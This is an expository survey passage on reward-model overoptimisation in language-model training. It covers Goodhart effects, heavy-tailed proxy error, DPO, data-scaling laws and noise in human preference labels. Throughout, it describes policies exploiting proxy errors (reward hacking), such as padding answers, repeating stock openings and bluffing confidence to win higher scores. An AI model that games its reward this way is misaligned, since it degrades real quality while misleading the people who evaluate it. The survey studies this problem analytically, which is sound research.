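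An obvious explanation for the fall is that the proxy contains random error and optimisation selects for it. Gao and colleagues worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose the proxy score is X + Z, where X is the true reward, Z is independent noise, and both are Gaussian. A response with proxy score s then has an expected true reward of

E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

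The formula is the linear regression of the true reward X on the score. Its slope is their covariance, Var(X), divided by the variance of the score, Var(X) + Var(Z), where Z is the noise. If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, the expected true reward rises by half as much as the score. If the noise has nine times the variance, it rises by a tenth as much. The slope is positive, so a higher score always means a higher expected true reward. Gao and colleagues also proved an approximate version for noise with any distribution, provided its range is narrow enough.

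The Gaussian case also explains why d is a natural scale. If proxy scores under the reference policy have variance v, the optimal policy at strength η raises the average score by ηv, at a KL of η²v/2. The gain is therefore √(2v) · d, which is linear in d. The true reward gains a fixed fraction of that, so it also rises linearly, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α to noise. The β term, which bends the curve downwards, must come from noise that either has more extreme values than a Gaussian or is not independent of the true reward.

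### Heavy-tailed error

Independent error can eliminate the gains of optimisation if extreme errors are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied *heavy-tailed* distributions, in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). They proved that if proxy scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

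The proof constructs the policy by raising the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold t to c/t and scaling down the probability of the rest. The average score rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of responses now score more than t. The KL divergence is about (c/t) · log((c/t) / P(score > t)). With a heavy tail, −log P(score > t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence tends to zero as t increases.

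Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and take c = 5. With t = 1,000, the new policy gives a response scoring above t once in 200 times. This raises its average score by 7.5, with a KL divergence from the original policy of 0.07 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the same rise requires a divergence of 0.00014 nats. If the scores were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, it would require 28 nats.

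If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than the reference policy, because a tiny KL divergence can't change the average of a light-tailed reward much. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. A developer monitoring KL would not notice it. The formula for the optimal policy from the first section also fails, because the normalising constant Z(x) is infinite for every η above zero.

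The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary penalised training would more likely increase both the score and the KL. They think the danger is greater when a developer fixes the KL in advance, because a policy can then gain more by making its few extreme responses more extreme than by improving the others. Best-of-N is less vulnerable because it multiplies the probability of any response by at most N. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, a bound on best-of-N's proxy reward that grows only as a power of log N.

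Kwa and colleagues also analysed selection by threshold, which keeps only responses whose proxy score exceeds t. Suppose the proxy's error is independent of the true reward. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward, the average true reward returns to the reference level as t grows. If the error is light-tailed and the true reward has no ceiling, the average true reward increases without limit. The outcome therefore depends on the relative thickness of the two tails, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also concludes from work on several families of distributions.

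Heavy-tailed independent error could thus make the true reward rise and then fall, but not below its starting level. With independent error, a better response always has a better chance of scoring above any given threshold, so selection can't favour worse responses on average. The same holds for best-of-N and exponential weighting, which also favour higher scores. However, the fitted best-of-N law predicts responses worse than the reference policy's beyond d = α/β. A decline that deep would require error that depends on the true reward.

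Measurements also provide evidence against heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly Gaussian. A smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were also roughly Gaussian, although Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. A policy that used the best one found in 1% of its responses would raise its average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13 nats.

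That search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the tests used two open reward models. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models might have had heavier tails. But based on the available evidence, they attribute the fall that Gao and colleagues observed to dependence between the error and the true reward.

### Error that is larger on worse responses

Gao and colleagues' own explanation is an example of such dependence. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the training data. These get the highest scores, but the extra length no longer improves them, so the link between score and quality weakens. They expect this effect to account for most of the β term, and they interpret the decrease in β with larger reward models as a gain in robustness.

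*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that Gaussian proxy scores are enough to make accuracy rise and then fall as N, the number of sampled answers, grows. In its model, right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. Accuracy rises at small N because of the difference in averages, then falls towards zero at large N because the highest score increasingly comes from the wider distribution of wrong answers.

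The highest of N Gaussian scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log N) standard deviations. Setting the two maxima equal gives the N at which wrong answers catch up:

N\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

N\* only approximates the crossover, and accuracy need not peak exactly there. N\* is also extremely sensitive to the spread of the scores. Suppose right answers score 1 higher than wrong ones on average, and the right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, N\* is about 260, but if it is 1.2, N\* is about 270,000. The reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one 73% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. Two reward models can therefore look almost identical on held-out comparisons but differ greatly in how far they can be optimised before accuracy falls.

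Error need not favour bad responses on average to do harm. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is a standard Gaussian and the error averages zero at every level of quality. The error has a variance of 4 for middling responses, with a true reward between −1 and 1, and is absent elsewhere. As the threshold rises, nearly all the selected responses come from the middling group, because only they have errors large enough to clear it. The average true reward approaches 1, the top of that group, instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues print a limit of 0, but better responses within the group clear the threshold more easily.)

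Overoptimisation can also occur when the overrated responses are common. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a model small enough to solve exactly starts with a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, the true reward rises to 0.67 as optimisation strengthens, then falls to 0.40 at η = 20. When the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, keeping the policy close to the reference policy gives little protection, because even a small change can exploit the error. In that case, the true reward falls to 0.04 while the proxy reward reaches 0.87.

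### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rashidinejad and Tian studied, relies on a rearrangement of the formula for the optimal policy:

r̂(x, y) = (1/η) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

Every policy therefore implies a reward. DPO puts this implied reward into the cross-entropy loss and adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons. DPO never optimises the policy against a fixed reward model, so one might expect it to avoid overoptimisation.

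Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimisation in direct alignment algorithms. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log ratios. They tried seven values of η for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, the models' win rate rose and then fell under all three methods.

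The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. With a weak penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. No comparison had been repeated by then, so repetition can't have caused the decline. Correcting for summary length did not remove it.

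Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N law, fitted about equally well, so the experiment is good evidence for the rise and fall but doesn't favour either formula. It is also a less strict test than the original, because GPT-4's verdict is a proxy for quality and did not generate the training labels.

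Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the loss does not determine how much probability goes to responses outside the data. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, with data containing one comparison that y₁ won against y₂ and one that y₂ won against y₁. If the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, any policy that does the same minimises the DPO loss. The loss is the same whether the two responses share all of the probability or almost none, with the rest going to y₃, which nobody has judged. In a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and the probability of the preferred sequence fell.

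An ordinary reward model has the same gap in its data, since no comparison constrains its score for y₃. With a separate reward model, however, the gap does harm only if the policy samples y₃ and the reward model scores it highly. Under DPO, fitting the comparisons can raise the probability of y₃ directly, with no later optimisation stage at which a developer could intervene.

### Newer models and other kinds of reward

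Overoptimisation still occurs with more capable models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used Qwen3 models, which are far stronger than those available in 2022. Their proxies were generative reward models, which read two stories and write down which is better, in some cases after reasoning at length. A 32-billion-parameter gold model labelled the training data. They trained the policies with online DPO, in which the proxy keeps judging new pairs of responses from the current policy.

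The gold model's ratings of the policies rose and then fell by an average of 60 Elo points with proxies that answered directly and 130 with proxies that reasoned first. (Elo ratings summarise the results of many pairwise contests.) In one run, a policy trained with a reasoning proxy peaked at 803 and ended at 501. By then, another policy, whose proxy had no training on preferences, was at 542. The reasoning proxies were nonetheless more accurate on held-out comparisons.

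Larger policies peaked earlier under the reasoning proxies. The two smallest were still near their best when the recorded training ended at about step 460, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly moved the peak, but they measured its position in KL, whereas Raychev and colleagues measured it in training steps. The two findings could both hold if larger policies reach the same KL in fewer steps.

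Overoptimisation also occurs with rewards that were not fitted to comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model learns from a grader that checks its answers against a list of criteria. On medical questions, the proxy and gold scores rose together at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Retraining the proxy does not always prevent overoptimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), policies overoptimised a numerical reward model within 200 steps of every update.

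### Noiseless labels and a judge without human biases

Gao and colleagues' labels contained no noise, because the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as the preferred one. They had also tried drawing labels at random, but abandoned this because the results were less clean. Their experiment therefore shows that overoptimisation can occur purely because a proxy generalises imperfectly from correct labels, but it can't show how much label noise worsens the problem.

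Later experiments suggest that label noise has a considerable effect on overoptimisation. In best-of-N tests by Coste and colleagues, averaging the scores of five reward models avoided overoptimisation when the labels were clean, but not when a quarter of them were flipped. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a set of simulated annotators, win rates rose and then fell with human labels and with simulated labels that included deliberate variability, but not with plain GPT-4 labels. Noise probably makes the decline start sooner, before the experiment ends rather than after. Aouad and colleagues have since used the known-reward design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless labels.

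Adding random noise does not make a reward model behave like a person. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the gold-model set-up as widely accepted, but notes that human preferences vary more than a model's. More seriously, human labels can be wrong in a consistent direction. If a gold model overrates confident answers, the experiment treats confident answers as better by definition and counts a policy that learns to bluff as a success. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They measured the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want.

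Their riddle about the sponge is an example of that second gap. The gold model gave the sentence about potholes 0.55 and the correct answer 0.48, so the experiment counted a wrong answer as an improvement. Raychev and colleagues found the problem on a larger scale. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy at its peak rating opened with the same line. They also had a different, larger model compare stories from the two kinds of training. It chose those from the direct-answer proxies in only 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm the gold model's ranking.

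The gold model and the proxies also often come from the same model family. Gao and colleagues built both on GPT-3 models, and Raychev and colleagues built both on Qwen3. Shared training can give a proxy some of the gold model's mistakes, which then count as agreement. A proxy trained on human labels shares no training with the people who judge it, so the true reward might start to fall earlier than these experiments suggest.

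One alternative design uses human labels instead of a known reward. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes a 2022 test in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in two, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. The second reward model exposes errors that arise by chance in one half of the data, but not a bias common to the judges, because both halves contain it.

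## How much optimisation a given amount of preference data supports

Gao and colleagues fitted laws that relate true reward to KL divergence for one reward model at a time. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a rule, supported by a theorem and an experiment, that also includes the number of comparisons, M. Under this rule, the highest true reward a policy can reach grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where K is the KL divergence, in nats, that the policy may use. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, and increasing either one has diminishing returns.

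### A selection problem with two budgets

The theorem concerns a simplified problem with many possible responses. Their true rewards are independent Gaussian variables with mean μ and standard deviation σ (not the logistic function σ of earlier sections). A judge compares M pairs of responses, chosen without regard to their rewards. Later, each response is available with probability p, whatever its reward. The optimised policy sees the M labels and picks one of the available responses. The reference policy picks without using the labels or the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The optimised policy may diverge from the reference policy by an average of K nats.

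*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar notion of availability. In its model, nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so a designer who identifies one good outcome must also supply a long list of alternatives in case that one is unattainable. For a language model, p can loosely stand for the chance that a past judgement is of any use for the current prompt.

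Aouad and colleagues prove that the policy's average gain over the reference policy is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M pairs contain at most 2M distinct responses, and on average at most 2pM of those will be available.

### Two short arguments for the ceiling

The limit from K follows from a fact in the first section: no policy's penalised objective can exceed (1/η) log Z. If the true reward, measured from μ, takes the place of the proxy, this becomes

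gain − K/η ≤ (1/η) log E_ref[exp(η(r\* − μ))].

The reference policy ignores rewards, so the rewards of its responses are ordinary Gaussian draws, and the average on the right is exp(η²σ²/2). Therefore

gain ≤ K/η + ησ²/2

for every positive η. The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved this half of the result for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and noted that no algorithm can exceed the limit. For a class of rewards with somewhat heavier tails, the limit rises to σ√(2K) + cK, where c depends on the tail.

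The limit from M comes from counting responses. The labels contain no information about a response that no judge has compared, so its expected reward remains μ. The most a policy can hope for is the best available response among those compared. Let G be the amount by which that response exceeds μ, or zero if none does. For any positive t, exp(tG) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(r\* − μ)) over the available compared responses. The average of exp(tG) is therefore at most

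1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of G is at most the logarithm of this quantity, so

average of G ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This has the same form as the first bound, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the best choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The second argument does not depend on how accurate the labels are. The ceiling would be the same even if judges reported the exact reward of every response they saw. More accurate labels can bring a policy closer to the ceiling, but only comparing more responses can raise it.

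### What the law implies for K and M

Once K reaches log(1 + 2pM), further divergence can't raise the ceiling, so in practice K should grow like log(pM). Best-of-N has a divergence of about log N − 1, so N should grow in proportion to pM. Because p is unknown for a real dataset, this rule is more useful for adjusting K when M changes than for choosing its initial value. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, justifies up to 6.2 more nats if pM is already large.

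The gain in reward is much smaller. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M rises from 2.53 to 3.55, a factor of 1.4. Doubling the initial 2.53 would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion. The ceiling grows somewhat faster when p is small, rising by a factor of 1.8 over the same range at p = 0.01.

To show that a policy can come near the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) responses and have the judge compare every pair among them. Noiseless labels then reveal the complete ranking. The policy draws about e^K of the ranked responses that are available and gives the best one. For large budgets this gains about

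σ √(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

The construction's gain matches the ceiling when K is the tighter limit. When data are the tighter limit and p is fixed, it falls short by a factor that approaches √2, because log √(2M) is half of log(2M). With 300,000 comparisons, p = 1 and no limit on K, the gain is about 3.2σ and the ceiling is 5.2σ. If p shrinks as fast as 1/√M, the construction guarantees no gain, so the √log M law depends on p staying reasonably large.

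Aouad and colleagues prove growth of the same order for noisy labels, but their proof is uninformative at practical dataset sizes. If rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.67 on the Bradley–Terry scale, about a third of labels differ from their noiseless versions, and the proof's allowance for ranking errors exceeds σ until M reaches roughly 10³⁹. For smaller datasets, the proof relies on a policy that uses a single comparison, and that policy's gain does not grow with M. The support for the law with noisy labels and realistic datasets is therefore experimental.

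### Why the theory predicts a plateau

The law has no term that makes true reward fall, because Aouad and colleagues assume an unusually good proxy. Their r̂ is the *posterior mean*, the average true reward of a response given all M labels, calculated from the correct prior distribution of rewards. Once the labels are known, the list of available responses reveals nothing more about the rewards. Whichever response a policy picks, its expected true reward is therefore its posterior mean. Averaged over all possible rewards and datasets,

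E[r\*(chosen response)] = E[r̂(chosen response)]

for every policy. A larger K gives the optimiser more policies to choose from, so the best average proxy reward can't fall as K grows. The average true reward is the same number, so it can't fall either. It levels off when the policy has used all the information in the labels.

Selecting the highest of several maximum likelihood estimates tends to select an overestimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose several options are equally good and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average with three options and by 1.54 with ten. If the three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the average excess drops to 0.22, because the highest estimate then usually belongs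 to the best option.

Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the winning estimate is, on average, at least as high as the winner's true value. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and that estimate is correct on average. The winner's true value is no higher than the best option's.

An inflated winning score does not by itself make true reward fall. When three options are equally good, choosing any of them gives the same true reward. True reward falls when some estimates are much less precise than others, because selection then favours the poorly measured options, such as arm 3 in the three-armed example.

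The posterior mean corrects for unequal precision by pulling uncertain estimates harder towards the prior. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference*, quote the statistician A. P. Dawid's explanation that using the data to choose which option to examine does not change a posterior that already conditions on all of them. This holds only if the posterior conditions on *all* the data. In one of their examples, ten options have true values that share a common component, and the highest measurement is 3.25. The posterior mean is 0.65 given that measurement alone, but 0.40 given also that it was the highest of ten.

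The equality between proxy and true reward also does not hold for each dataset separately. Suppose an analyst gives each reward in the three-armed example an independent standard Gaussian prior. After arm 3's lucky win, its posterior mean is about 0.2 above arm 1's. This is far better than its infinite MLE, but it is the same lead as in the earlier example with finite scores, where true reward rose and then fell towards zero. A posterior-mean proxy can therefore still be overoptimised on a particular dataset. The theory guarantees only that such losses balance out against cases in which a new arm with the same record really is better.

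That promise also holds only if the prior is right. Ben-Haim raises this as the main difficulty with the Bayesian remedy. It is a serious difficulty for language models because nobody knows the true distribution of quality among possible responses. Ordinary reward-model training does not calculate a posterior mean under any stated prior.

Marklund and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar model. They prove that if a proxy contains too little information about the true reward, an agent that fully optimises it does worse than an agent acting on no information. The two models differ in what a policy loses by leaving its default behaviour. In Marklund and colleagues' model, uninformed behaviour is mostly harmless, while the outcomes that a capable agent could bring about are mostly bad. The reference policy in Aouad and colleagues' model doesn't take reward into account,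 so an unfamiliar response is no worse on average than a familiar one.

A fine-tuned language model is closer to the first case, since training on demonstrations makes good responses more probable. A proxy that ignores this information can lead the policy from good responses to poor ones. But Marklund and colleagues also prove that weak optimisation can help. Under mild conditions, however little information the designer can supply, there is a proxy and a strength of optimisation that together improve on the uninformed policy.

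Mroueh accounts for the fall in true reward by subtracting a term for the proxy's overestimation from the KL upper bound on reward. The result matches the shape of the observed curves, but Mroueh assumes the size of the term rather than deriving it from the amount of data.

### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with the known-reward design. They took 1,000 training prompts from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and generated 600 responses to each with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They split each set of responses into 300 separate pairs, and a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled all 300,000 pairs. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained for one pass on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

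For evaluation, they used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They optimised against each proxy using best-of-N, with N up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8.0 nats), and by applying the exponential weights of the optimal KL-regularised policy to the same responses. They recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached and fitted a + b·f(M) to the results at ten values of M.

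For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-N, the fits explained the following shares of the variation in peak reward:

| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Returns therefore clearly diminish steeply, but it is not clear that they follow √log M rather than log M. In a paired test across prompts, √log M did not fit significantly better for this proxy. It did fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, with an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and about 0.97 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

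With Bradley–Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels, the fits were looser, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963 for √log M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, log M fit about as well or slightly better, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951 under best-of-N and 0.949 against 0.947 under exponential weighting. For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy, √log M fit slightly better under both methods. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out and the predicted curve to appear clearly.

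The two formulas are hard to tell apart using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, because curves that share endpoints over that range never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. Their forecasts are also similar, since a further thousandfold increase in data would add 85% of that rise under √log M and 111% under log M. For a developer deciding how much data to buy, the slow growth under both formulas matters more than the choice between them.

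### From independent responses to real reward models

The theorem and the experiment differ most on generalisation. In the theorem, a comparison gives no information about responses other than the two compared. The test prompts were all new, so no judge had compared any responses to them, and the theorem taken literally predicts no gain. The gains came entirely from what the proxies had learned about responses in general. Because a real reward model can generalise in this way, the ceiling is not a strict limit on it. If it had learned an accurate general rule for quality, it could rank any number of new responses, and only K would limit the gain.

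Marklund and colleagues recognise the same limitation in their model and consider an extension in which similar outcomes form groups that share a reward. M would then be the number of *kinds* of response that judges have compared. This would make the logarithmic law more plausible for language models, but the experiment did not count these kinds.

The larger datasets also covered more prompts and trained the proxy for more steps. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons and each training step used 600, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and gave the proxy one step, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and gave it 500 steps. Part of the improvement attributed to M may therefore come from more varied prompts or longer training. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see a different curve.

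The fits also use only the height of each peak, so they don't test the prediction of a plateau or reflect any decline after the peak. Aouad and colleagues located each peak with gold scores, which a developer working with human judges would not have.

Departures from Gaussian rewards seem to matter less. Gold scores on four test prompts all had negative skewness, between −0.22 and −0.75, yet the pattern across prompts still followed the law. However, the judge was a model, so the labels contained random error but no human bias. Aouad and colleagues also fixed the comparisons in advance and left adaptively collected data to future work.

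Finally, they selected and reweighted existing responses but did not train a policy, which matters when applying the rule for K. Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. They also point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which increases its divergence without improving its responses. A trained policy could therefore reach a divergence of log(pM) nats well before it had improved as much as the data could support.

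## How noisy human preference labels are

Two judges can disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose opinion on a pair of responses splits 60/40. Even if every judge reads carefully and answers honestly, 40% of the labels go against the majority, and two random judges disagree 48% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for this disagreement with a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, between the two responses. It does not account for corrupt labels from judges who misread a response, hit the wrong button or never read the prompt, and fitting the model to those labels gives the wrong reward difference.

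Vote counts alone can't distinguish honest disagreement from corrupted labels, because random clicks can produce the same split as a narrower real majority. Distinguishing disagreement from corruption requires other evidence, such as repeated judgements by the same person or people's reasons for disagreeing.

### How often annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotators' labels from two datasets whose makers had previously released only the combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, meaning that they preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Weighted Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect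 agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

A divergence rate of 39% is not evidence of corruption, because even four careful judges disagree at least once on 71% of pairs when one response leads by 1. Three of the researchers classified the causes of disagreement in 50 divergent pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and mistakes in a response, which some annotators may have missed, in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from taste. The samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, but the conclusion would be wrong only if carelessness were far more common than it looks.

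Published agreement figures are often much higher than raw agreement because they are calculated after disagreements have been removed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected three to five labels per pair on a six-point scale without ties, and the raw κ was 0.489. Keeping the three most similar labels for each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs on which even those differed widely, raised κ to 0.843. Dropping pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878, without any annotator having changed a label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) filtered outlying labels and contested pairs in the same way and reports a κ of 0.890 for some 40,000 pairs, labelled by more than 6,400 people. Because the filtered figures describe only the cleaned datasets, developers can't use them to estimate how often a new label would be reliable.

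Filtering also leaves the reward model with no direct evidence about contested pairs, and combining labels by majority vote exaggerates the leads on the pairs that remain. If A truly leads by 1, a majority of five judges prefers A 88% of the time, and a reward model fitted to the majority labels learns a lead of 1.95. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect on MultiPref pairs with high agreement, where a reward model trained on majority labels gave the favoured response a 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for one trained on every label. Doubling the leads has the same effect on the optimised policy as doubling η.

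Smaller, more recent studies show where people disagree. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. After the researchers excluded the person who agreed least with the others, agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's α, a measure similar to κ, was 0.47). In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and another picked a winner. When both picked a winner, κ averaged 0.68.

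People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 judgements of answers to their own questions. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 59% for preferences they had first called slight and 74% for strong ones. If each judgement were an independent draw, 68% consistency would mean that people pick their usual favourite about 80% of the time. With so few judgements, the true consistency could easily be ten points higher or lower.

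Some disagreement between annotators comes from unclear instructions. After *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) clarified its instructions, the share of comparisons without disagreement among three annotators rose from 63% to 75%.

### What a label-error detector can estimate

Several of the datasets in common use have only one label per pair, so nobody can measure disagreement in them directly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* instead reports the share of labels that an automatic detector flagged as suspect:

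| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The detector is Cleanlab, open-source software that uses a method Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021. In outline, the method trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, so that no label influences its own prediction. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the classifier gives to that class on examples with that label. If the classifier gives examples labelled "good" an average probability of 0.8 of being good, an example labelled "bad" is suspect when its probability of being good is 0.8 or more.

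A flag therefore means that one classifier gave the label a low probability. The label may be wrong, the classifier may be wrong, or the judge may honestly hold a minority view. When A leads by 1, 27% of honest labels favour B, and even a perfect classifier would give them a low probability. The method can also miss errors. If judges consistently overrate long answers, the classifier learns to do the same and may flag the few correct labels.

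The two highest estimates have a further problem. The detector works on single responses labelled good or bad, not on pairs. For HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers could get these labels by splitting numerical scores at the median, but HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, contains only comparisons. Its 321,600 samples are exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that every preferred response was labelled good and every rejected one bad. But a rejected answer to an easy question can be better than a preferred answer to a hard one, so the detector could flag both labels even though both comparisons were correct.

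If 47.77% of the comparisons in SHP, a dataset drawn from online forums, really were random flips, no reward model could correctly predict SHP's held-out labels more than about 52% of the time. The estimated noise rates are also poor predictors of how useful a dataset is. HelpSteer's estimated rate is less than a tenth of HH-RLHF's, but Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B reward models trained on either dataset scored no more than 60% on a set of difficult chat comparisons, where guessing scores 50%. The same model trained on HelpSteer2 scored over 80%.

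### Models of label noise

The simplest noise model supposes that every label flips with the same probability ε. If a careful judge would prefer A with probability p, the recorded label favours A with probability

q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

As long as ε is below one half, flips shrink A's lead without reversing it. At ε = 0.2, a lead of 1 shrinks to 0.57 and a lead of 3 to 1.22. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, suppose that an annotator judges a share c of pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. This is equivalent to a flip rate of (1 − c)/2, because a coin toss gives the wrong label half the time.

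There is little evidence that labels flip at a fixed rate, though the assumption is convenient. If people had stable preferences and a flip rate of 0.2, they would repeat 68% of their choices, the same share as in the three-day test. But they would also be equally consistent on slight and strong preferences, and the observed rates were 59% for slight preferences and 74% for strong ones. This difference suggests that the noise varies between pairs, though 75 judgements are too few to be sure.

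Under pair-dependent noise, some comparisons have a higher error rate than others. The usual evidence for it is that labels are less reliable on contested pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the best re-labelling procedure matched the original human labels on 93% of uncontroversial pairs and 84% of controversial ones. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between Llama-3.1-8B's scores and human scores was 0.43 over 500 pairs but 0.25 over the 300 most contested. Neither result proves that noise is pair-dependent, because the Bradley–Terry model also implies more disagreement when two responses are close in quality.

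Strong preferences in opposite directions are harder to explain with that model. Zhang and colleagues found them on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. People should have only slight preferences between nearly equal responses, so these pairs suggest that people have different reward functions. Zhang and colleagues fitted a distribution of rewards to each response, which separated contested pairs from uncontested ones better than a single score did. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also models disagreement for each pair, using vote proportions from four datasets with several labels per pair.

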